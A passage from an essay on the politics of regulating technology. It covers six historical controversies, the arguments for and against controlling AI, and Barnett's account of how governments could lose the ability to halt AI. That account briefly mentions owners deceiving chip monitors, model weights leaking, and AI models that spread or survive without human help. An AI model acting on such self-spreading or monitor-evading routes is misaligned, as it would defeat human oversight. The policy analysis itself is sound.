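The charge of political bias probably did more damage. In the 1970s board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff, and in 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". OTA then stopped letting board members place aides on its staff. In 1984 a physicist working for the office wrote in a paper that President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space was too unlikely to work as advertised to be a basis for national policy. The paper had not gone through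 OTA's usual panels, and the Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. Two fuller OTA studies were also discouraging, which suggests that he had judged the technology correctly, but many Republicans remembered the office as an opponent.

So OTA could make enemies just by giving advice, because an unfavorable report can cost a project its funding. Its larger problem was that it had few supporters. It dealt mainly with committee chairmen, and the many new members elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. A few Republicans defended it, but a last attempt to fold it into another agency failed. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* quotes the former congressman Robert Filner on Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House: "He had to cut something. OTA didn't have much political support."

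The compromises that got OTA through Congress had left it vulnerable. The benefits of better-informed legislation are spread so thinly that nobody organizes to protect them. Environmental groups would probably have fought for an agency that could take polluters to court, but industry would have opposed such an agency from the start. Closing OTA involved some partisan resentment and perhaps some retaliation for the missile reports, but the fight was not bitter and the public barely noticed.

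### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, and scientists who took its money had to follow them.

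Toffler had promised scientists that control would leave discovery alone, yet here the discoverers themselves asked for limits on it.

The public joined the argument that summer, when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings at which eminent scientists contradicted one another. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it, and asked a board of residents, including a nun and a heating-oil dealer, to study the question. After questioning experts for months, the board recommended early in 1977 that the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote them into law. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so a temporary ban does not have to drive a technology away.

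The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, so members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to them. Kennedy wanted an independent commission to run the system, and legislators disagreed about whether towns like Cambridge should be free to set stricter rules. Biologists who had welcomed their own guidelines lobbied against the bills, helped by new evidence that the standard laboratory bacterium was unlikely to survive in the human gut. Kennedy gave up his bill that autumn, and none of the others passed. NIH soon began to relax its guidelines.

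The arguments were heated, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to see the episode as a mistake. But there were only faint signs of bitterness. The proposal to override local rules counts as a mild attempt to take away towns' power to decide, and it failed along with the bills.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power produced the most bitter of the six conflicts. In its early years the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress supervised it. Critics, including some nuclear scientists, argued that one agency could not do both jobs honestly. Congress split the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The critics had helped to take decisions about nuclear power away from both bodies, although there were also administrative reasons for the changes.

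In the 1980s, supporters of nuclear power tried to get around local opposition. Suffolk County in New York concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham, a new reactor on Long Island, and refused to help plan for it. Since the plant needed an evacuation plan to get its license, the county's refusal was close to a veto. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the owner's own plan. The owner still agreed with the state in 1989 to close Shoreham, which never went into commercial operation.

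In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Austria had already built a nuclear plant when it held a referendum in 1978, and 50.5 percent voted against using it. In Spain the Basque separatist group ETA, which had wider aims than stopping reactors, bombed the Lemóniz plant and murdered two of its chief engineers.

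Several things made compromise over nuclear power difficult. By the time opposition became serious, utilities had spent huge sums on plants that had no other use. This illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is established. The people who lived near a plant bore most of the risk of an accident, while the electricity went to a whole region. Many people also associated reactors with nuclear weapons and objected to them on moral grounds, which safety measures such as evacuation plans did not address.

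The resulting rules varied widely. Austria banned nuclear power, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Rising construction costs and slower growth in demand would have stopped many of the orders even without opposition, though both the industry and its opponents often attribute the halt to the opponents.

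### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops allow a comparison that the other cases do not, because the same products were received differently on two continents. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to regulate them. American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and few shoppers noticed. Farmers and seed companies gained, and no particular group seemed to lose.

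The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. So when officials said that GM food was safe, many Europeans did not believe them. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and protesters tore up trial fields. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. It then required labels on GM food and records that traced it back to the farm, and since 2015 it has let member countries ban the growing of GM crops.

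The American government, seed companies and many biologists resisted. The United States, Canada and Argentina asked the World Trade Organization to overrule European governments, and in 2006 it ruled that their delay in approving GM crops had broken trade rules. In Britain, a research institute suspended the biochemist Árpád Pusztai in 1998 after he said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. His supporters considered this a punishment for speaking out. The institute's defenders pointed out that he had announced unpublished results, which other scientists then found unconvincing.

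The argument returned to the United States over labels. In 2012 seed and food companies spent more than $40 million, several times what their opponents spent, to defeat a Californian ballot measure that would have required labels on genetically modified food. The measure lost narrowly. Vermont then passed a labelling law, and in 2016, a few weeks after it took effect, Congress preempted it with a weaker federal one. The episode shows that a technology can spread quietly for 15 years before a serious fight over it begins.

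### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic gases that manufacturers put into spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry called this an unproven theory and warned of lost jobs, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Many shoppers had already stopped buying those cans, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants, some of which were cheaper.

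Refrigeration was harder, because the obvious replacements cost more. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the search when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American environmentalists were also suing to force stricter domestic rules, and American producers did not want to face them while foreign competitors carried on as before. In 1986 their trade association and DuPont endorsed international limits. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

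The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and gave developing countries ten extra years. Some European producers suspected that the Americans wanted the treaty because they were ahead on substitutes. That would make DuPont one of Yandle's bootleggers, businesses that support a regulation because they profit from it. But DuPont had opposed limits for more than a decade, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The US Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in 1988.

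Before the treaty, the conflict had consisted mostly of lobbying, advertising and attacks on the evidence. President Reagan's officials had disagreed over the treaty, and his interior secretary was ridiculed after reports that he favored hats and sunglasses instead. The dispute was mild compared with the one over nuclear power, and it produced the strictest international rule of the six.

### Quiet politics

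A dispute can be calm because everyone is content or because one side is winning without having to fight. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) offers a way to tell these apart. He studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but interest almost no one else, and found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience here means how much weight voters give an issue, whatever their opinion of it.

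When voters pay little attention to a technical subject, legislators expect no reward for studying it and no punishment for getting it wrong. They defer to people who understand it, who usually work for the industry. Culpepper thinks this deference and skilled lobbying give managers more influence than campaign donations do. When voters pay more attention, reporters cover the issue, politicians see votes in opposing the industry, and legislators stop relying on the managers, even though the managers know as much as before.

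The SST follows this pattern closely. In a speech preserved by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the program's director complained about the abuse he was receiving and said that 24 congressional committees had studied the plane and endorsed it. They had done so in years when few voters were paying attention. Time's *Showdown on the SST* described the final campaign by industry and labor as the kind of massive lobbying that had always worked before.

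The theory predicts that business loses its special advantage in noisy fights, not that it loses every one. American Affairs describes a study by the political scientist Mark Smith, which found that on more than 2,000 issues where the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, the chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Business can sometimes win the public over, as the food companies did in California. In Switzerland, according to Culpepper (2021) in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, business associations helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by persuading voters that it would kill small firms. He also notes that business does worse when it is divided, and that powerful unions in Denmark use quiet politics too. The biologists who preferred NIH guidelines to an act of Congress did something similar.

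In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen add that issues become salient because people make them so. The salience of GM soybeans differed across the Atlantic, even though the beans were the same. Shurcliff sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear the SST, and these maps raised its salience more than any change in the aircraft did.

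Public attention also affects how bitter a dispute looks. When few people are following an issue, a company that can get a clause rewritten in committee has no reason to spend millions on an election. The early calm over GM crops in the United States is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans would have wanted more control if asked.

### Why some controls pass easily

Four conditions seem to make a severe fight less likely, although none of them is reliable by itself.

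Good substitutes most clearly make these fights less bitter. People who gave up CFC spray cans could still use deodorant, and biologists working under the NIH guidelines could still do nearly all their experiments. But the substitute has to suit the people who would otherwise resist. Without the SST, airline passengers could still fly on ordinary jets, but the Boeing engineers hired to build it could still lose their jobs.

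It also helps if some producers can profit from the rule. When DuPont changed its position, it divided the industry and gave governments a partner who could vouch that the switch was possible. European supermarkets helped in a similar but smaller way by advertising food without GM ingredients. Nuclear utilities had nothing similar to gain, because the rules their opponents wanted would have made their plants worthless.

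Early agreement among scientists does not reliably keep a fight from turning bitter. It worked at Asilomar, where the rules would bind the scientists themselves. Agreement on CFCs came late, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. Most scientists who studied GM food thought the approved products were safe, but this did little to calm Europeans who had stopped trusting official experts. Agreement probably helps only where the public already trusts the scientists.

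Low stakes make resistance less worthwhile. At the time of Asilomar there was almost no recombinant DNA industry. CFCs were a minor business for DuPont. Europeans lost little by refusing GM crops because food was plentiful and many of the losers were American exporters, who could not vote in European elections. Stakes depend partly on timing, as Collingridge saw, so a government that acts early can sometimes do so while they are still low.

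These conditions tend to occur together, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. With CFCs, substitutes existed, a producer stood to gain and the stakes were modest, so nobody can tell which condition mattered most.

The sample is also biased, because people remember fights better than routine regulation. In the mid-twentieth century, many American shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet. States began to ban them in the 1950s, and hardly anyone objected. Few people could now name the law on lie detectors that followed OTA's report. Historians also seldom write about proposed controls that an industry quietly blocked. Leaving out both kinds of case makes the politics of technology look more bitter than it usually is. The cases below can show that bitter conflict happens and what makes it worse, but not how common it is.

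| Case | Who wanted control | Who resisted, and why | Marks of bitterness | Rule that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supersonic transport** | Citizens' and environmental groups, some scientists, critics of public spending | Aerospace firms, unions and the White House, for jobs and prestige | Close votes across party lines; retaliation against science advisers | End of funding in 1971, then a ban on sonic booms over land |
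| **Office of Technology Assessment** | Members of Congress who wanted early warnings and independent advice | Opponents of regulation at first; later, budget-cutters and Republicans who saw bias | A partisan split; possibly retaliation for the missile reports | An advisory office without power to regulate, which Congress stopped funding in 1995 |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Biologists, then the city of Cambridge and some members of Congress | Biologists who feared rigid laws | A failed attempt to override local rules | NIH guidelines and local ordinances, but no federal law |
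| **Nuclear power** | Residents near plants, environmental groups, some scientists | Utilities and governments, for sunk costs and energy supply | A close referendum; attempts to take away powers of decision; mass arrests, bombings and murders | Anything from stricter licensing to a complete ban, depending on the country |
| **GM crops** | European campaigners, shoppers and governments; later, American supporters of labels | Seed and food companies, the US government and many biologists, for sales and trade | Heavy spending on a ballot measure; preemption; a disputed suspension; destruction of crops | A six-year halt, labels and national bans in Europe; light rules and a weak labelling law in the United States |
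| **CFCs** | Atmospheric scientists and environmental groups, then the US government | Chemical producers, until the largest changed sides | Almost none | A ban on most CFC spray cans in the United States, then binding international cuts |

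## What are the arguments against control, and do they hold?

People who oppose a control on technology usually accept safety as an aim, but argue that the rule will defeat that aim or that its drawbacks are too great. The economist Albert Hirschman found the same pattern in two centuries of resistance to civil rights, wider voting and the welfare state, and sorted the arguments into three theses (*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, 1988). Perversity is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, as when critics of the English Poor Laws said that helping the poor created more of them. Futility is the claim that the reform will change nothing important. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something valuable that society has already won.

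The six main arguments against controlling technology all fit this scheme. Three are usually perversity arguments: that delay leads to deaths the technology would have prevented, that regulators know too little to write good rules, and that large firms will use the rules against small ones. The claim that a banned technology will go ahead elsewhere is a futility argument. The other two are jeopardy arguments, that control threatens the freedom of research, speech and enterprise, and that it threatens limited government because enforcement requires power.

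An argument can follow a familiar pattern and still be correct. Hirschman thought that perverse effects were claimed far more often than they occurred, but he granted that some are real. He also noted that progressives make the same arguments when their opponents are in power. Often the side effect exists but is too small to matter. Seatbelts, he wrote, may make some drivers careless but are unlikely to raise the total number of deaths.

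Hirschman also saw that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to combine. A rule that fails to slow AI cannot cause deaths by slowing it. To make both arguments, opponents have to claim that the rule will slow some developers but not others, which is a narrower and more plausible claim.

### The cost of delay

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The Fortune article asked in reply who was trying to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end.

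The accusation of murder is overblown, but Andreessen has a point. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment is as dead as one whom a bad treatment kills, and regulators tend to notice only the second. The costs of delay therefore belong in the sum. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs one million lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

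1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percentage points.

A fall in the risk from 5 percent to 4.9875 percent would be enough for the delay to break even. The required fall is still small with a much higher estimate of the lives lost to the delay. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would only need to lower the risk by 0.78 percentage points to break even.

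This calculation leaves out future people. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations, so anyone who counts them will accept a delay in exchange for a much smaller reduction in risk. Some philosophers think that people who may never exist have no claim on us, so they would not change the figure.

Both inputs are also guesses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Someone could therefore easily claim that almost any rule would change the probability by 0.0125 percentage points, and nobody could check the claim.

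The most serious omission is that a delay may not lower the risk at all. If it raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points, the expected cost would be another million lives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how this could happen. In its model, a pause removes the danger of taking the next step in capability, but the danger from existing systems continues. A pause of δ months changes the total hazard by

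ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × v

Here m is the monthly rate at which safety knowledge grows, and w is the monthly danger from existing systems. The net saving per month, v, is the protection that this knowledge will give later, minus w. If m is 0.1, a twelve-month pause adds only as much danger from existing systems as seven months at the initial rate, because those systems become safer during the pause. If researchers learn nothing, v is −w and a pause of δ months adds δ × w of danger. The model assumes that after the pause the developer resumes exactly the path it would have followed. A developer that rushed to catch up could lose some of the benefit.

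In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful case against a long delay. He counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 percent.

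The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent. The formula also ignores how the years are shared out. By its logic, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain would be acceptable if the other 3 percent could then live for 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42. Most people would call that monstrous, which suggests they care about more than expected years of life. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be right if future generations count. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

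Bostrom's practical advice is milder than the 97 percent figure might lead readers to expect. When his model lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is low, and usually to wait less than ten years if it is higher. The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and negligible progress makes it pointless. In many of the cases he considers, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and a government that enforced such a pause would be controlling the technology.

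### The $600 billion estimate

Opponents of control also estimate the financial cost of delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, on the theory that differing state rules slow AI adoption.

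Cheaper government contracts account for $39 billion of this. CCIA expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 percent figure.

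The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue from a larger economy, and this part of the estimate is badly wrong. CCIA took its growth figure from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. CCIA uses the same 1.5 percent as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it. That would be correct only if state laws would otherwise wipe out every gain from AI, but CCIA claims only that they would slow adoption.

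Applying CCIA's 20 percent to the tax revenue too would cut the $561 billion to about $112 billion. If preemption raised adoption by 5 percent, the figure would be $28 billion. Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate was that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA thus attributes 50 percent more to a single change in the law than Arnon expected from all of AI.

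Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. The later version used a lower forecast of AI's effect on growth, but the figure more than doubled because CCIA changed how it added up the gains. The May version assumed a flat $120 billion of extra output a year, while the November version assumed the yearly gain would grow to $659 billion by 2035. Neither version subtracts anything for harm the state laws might prevent. The larger figure was still in circulation in November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that it rested on CCIA's own assumptions. Preemption may well save some money, but we can't tell how much from this estimate.

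### Rules written in ignorance

Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, gave the best-known statement of the argument from ignorance. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argued that the default should be "innovation allowed", and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to prove the need. He reasoned that people learn what a technology does by using it, and that a government that plans for every worst case will prevent the best outcomes. In *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published in Reason, he says that governments following strict precaution would have banned "planes, trains, and automobiles".

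The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give more specific examples. A law might classify all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, even though some systems decide claims and others only turn scanned pages into text. It might make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every setting in which customers use it, even though no developer could foresee them all. Rules like these can also lock in today's products and business models.

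Learning by trial and error works when the errors are visible and small enough to survive. It worked for early aircraft because a crash was easy to see, killed few people and taught designers something. Even so, governments now certify an airliner before it carries passengers. CFCs did not meet either condition well, because the damage was invisible and came years after people used the spray cans.

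Thierer accepts some precaution, including limits on uranium and bazookas. He thinks it makes most sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But some serious harms don't meet all five conditions. In 1974 ozone loss from CFCs was a prediction, so a legislator who required all five would have done nothing about them. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe isn't "highly probable" either, but it would be strange to ignore it for that reason.

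Regulators' ignorance is a better reason to write rules that officials can correct than to have no rules. Hirschman expected perverse effects to be fairly rare where governments act in small, repeated steps, because officials can notice a mistake and fix it. Thierer defends experimentation with technology on the same grounds. Both arguments fail when the mistake becomes entrenched, whether it is a bad rule or a dangerous technology.

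Some rules also produce the missing knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. They also reject the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

### Freedom and the power to restrict it

Some opponents object to control on moral grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle explains much of the opposition to California's 2024 AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting themselves, but others were scholars and advocates who did not share the bill's assumptions about catastrophe and thought the government was exceeding its authority.

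Bystanders' freedom is at stake as well as developers'. If a company's product might kill them, bystanders can reasonably reject being exposed to that danger for the company's benefit. The principle of freedom doesn't settle whether the company needs their consent or they need the company's. It is more useful for comparing how much different rules restrict freedom. A ban on publishing research or software restricts expression directly, whereas a duty to report accidents hardly restricts it.

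In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 restatement, Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about the powers that enforcement would require. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a rule has, the stronger its justification should be.

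A serious attempt to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands would require licenses for new models and limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As training became cheaper, more people could build such models, and the government would have to watch more people.

One argument against control is that such powers tend to grow, but the historical examples offered for this are mixed. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have outlawed any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly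 helped someone commit a crime. The government retreated in both cases, but a third example, the FBI surveillance that grew out of terrorist attacks with dynamite, lasted.

Controls on AI could escalate, but that is far from inevitable, and leaving AI uncontrolled would not keep power dispersed either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list mass surveillance and the concentration of power among the dangers of AI. Their fairest demand is that supporters of control say where they would stop.

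The two authors accept many controls. They favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They would also screen orders for synthetic biological materials. They regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention and have few objections to voluntary testing before release. They object mostly to licensing and bans on open-weight models, so they disagree with many supporters of control less than the slogans on either side suggest.

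Their main alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it starts, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. In 2025 they thought that automated tools for finding these flaws tended to favor defenders. By 2026 they warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that the transition would not be smooth by default. They concede that resilience requires competent routine government, which they think the United States largely lacks. An opponent of licensing who relies on resilience therefore has to explain who will pay for it and carry it out.

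### Can anyone stop a technology?

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that trying to control technology is futile. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that technology was becoming powerful enough to affect the whole planet, and he considered the danger extreme. He still called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution" and gave three reasons.

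Von Neumann argued that the sciences are so intertwined that a ban on dangerous technology would work in the long run only if it ended all technological progress. Nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs", he wrote, because the same technique is often both useful and dangerous. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already solved the problems that made it necessary. Prohibition also contradicted the spirit of the industrial age, and he thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

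The Montreal Protocol is a clear exception to von Neumann's argument, since countries agreed to it without a world government and before ozone loss had become a disaster for people. But CFCs had little military value, and industry could replace them. His argument is much stronger for a general-purpose technology such as computing. A language model that helps chemists design medicines may also help them design poisons, and the methods for building language models are already widely known.

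History is also evidence against the idea that progress is unstoppable. Mokyr, whom Reason quotes at length, called technological progress "a temporary and vulnerable process" with many powerful enemies, and thought that for most of history technology had normally changed slowly or not at all. Anyone who warns that regulation will kill innovation must agree that progress is vulnerable, so they cannot also call it unstoppable, unless they mean that a rule would stop it in one country while a rival goes ahead.

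Delay is easier to achieve than prohibition. Von Neumann thought military secrecy kept dangerous knowledge separate for perhaps five years, which he dismissed because he wanted a permanent barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on access to AI gain a few months at most, but they accept that defenders could use the time to prepare. Such a short delay is useful mainly if defenders do prepare.

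Von Neumann called for new political forms and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", not for governments to do nothing. This approach rules out a single grand ban but still allows considerable control.

### Whom the rules protect

The capture argument is that large firms will shape the rules to keep out small ones. Compliance often has a fixed cost. A company with $100 billion in revenue can easily pay for a $10 million safety audit, but the same audit would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million in the bank. Companies do seek rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, as Yandle's coal producers did.

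Narayanan and Kapoor add that capture could make AI less safe. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on each model, and a flaw in one model will expose every product that uses it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to check the companies' safety work.

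Large firms do not always behave as this argument predicts. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he signed anyway. If CCIA's members had expected the law to shield them from smaller competitors, they would have had a reason to support it. They may still want capture, though, through a weaker federal law that they can help to write.

How heavily a rule burdens small firms depends largely on its design. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that most start-ups cannot afford. The fixed costs of compliance usually weigh more on small firms, but a threshold like this puts them mainly on large ones. It may need frequent revision as computing becomes cheaper.

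Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules. The managers Culpepper studied usually got their way by keeping an issue out of public view, and blocking a proposal in committee protects an industry just as a license does. Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture as an enemy, but his firm invests in start-ups that would profit from lighter rules. He has as clear an interest in the outcome as an established company that asks for licensing, but neither interest determines whether a rule is good.

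## What are the arguments for control, and do they hold?

Supporters of control make five main arguments. A technology may do catastrophic harm that nobody can reverse, or place burdens on people who never agreed to bear them. It may change life faster than workers and institutions can adjust. It may let private companies make choices that the public should make, or remove human control over decisions about life and the use of force. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and much of the disagreement over remedies arises because people start from different arguments.

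All five arguments are incomplete in the same way, because a government rule can make matters worse even when a technology is dangerous or unfair. Supporters therefore have to defend the rule as well as their complaint about the technology.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument from catastrophe has three premises: the technology could do enormous damage, the damage would be permanent, and a rule could make it less likely. If all three are true, trial and error is a poor guide. The break-even calculation for delaying AI showed how small a reduction in risk would be enough to justify a delay.

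The best objection to arguments from huge stakes is that they can justify almost anything. If a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is reason enough to delay AI, the same chance that AI will prevent a deadly pandemic is reason enough to hurry. Evidence about past technologies doesn't help much, since none has wiped out humanity. Supporters of a rule therefore need to describe how the harm would happen and how the rule would stop it.

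### How governments could lose the choice

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) makes an argument that requires a skeptic to accept less. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but he asks whether governments that see no need for restraint today could still impose it if they changed their minds.

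Barnett would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that helps people get around the cap. People could keep using existing models. Barnett focuses on training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

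He describes 15 ways to lose this option, in four groups.

| Group | How governments would lose the option | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Smuggling and ordinary sales scatter chips, factories spread to more countries, or owners learn to deceive the monitors | Difficult for scattered chips and factories; possible for failed monitoring |
| **Training cap** | Developers train across many small clusters or find methods that need less computing, and limits on research fail | Almost impossible for new methods; difficult for the rest |
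| **Dangerous models** | A developer trains one, its files leak or it goes on public release, or a model spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| **Politics** | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, or governments cannot agree on inspections and enforcement | Difficult for dependence and geopolitical change; possible for the rest |

More efficient training is a good example of how an option can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100,000 times as much computing as one home graphics card can supply in a year. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the card will be enough after

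ln(100,000) ÷ ln(r) years.

That is about ten and a half years if r is 3, and less than three years if r is 60. Faster graphics cards would shorten both periods. The trend is real, but the published estimates do not establish whether governments have a decade or hardly any time.

Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it may not help. A leading open model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training produces many copies. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore wants to prevent dangerous models from being trained. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would qualify even if it seemed otherwise harmless.

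Barnett's case for acting early follows from this difference in reversibility. He thinks nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get one too late. His proposals are meant to keep the option of restraint open. Suppose these early measures cost C, the probability that governments later want restraint is p, and the probability that the measures then make the difference between success and failure is q. If restraint would then be worth B, the measures are worth taking when p × q × B is greater than C. If p and q are both 10 percent and B is $10 trillion, the measures are worth $100 billion. If p is only 1 percent, they are worth $10 billion. Barnett calls the present cost "relatively small" but gives no figure.

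Some of Barnett's steps rest on things that are already happening. Smugglers move AI chips across borders, and companies publish methods for distributed training and are trying to automate their own research. Other steps are conjecture. Barnett labels two of them speculative: a way to make AI chips without giant factories, which he thinks is unlikely soon, and a new kind of AI that needs far less computing. He also raises the possibility that future models could survive and spread without human help. The most important conjecture is that catastrophically dangerous models could arrive soon, for which he cites other people's forecasts. He also grants that many of the routes would make restraint harder but not impossible, so his window may close gradually and never completely.

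Another objection is political, which is that a government with bad intentions would inherit the monitoring used to control AI. Barnett observes that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it, and he sees this as an advantage because the monitoring would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt. But if chips had to report their location in order to work, an autocrat could use those reports to find his opponents' computers as well as to enforce a safety rule.

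### Can early rules stay correctable?

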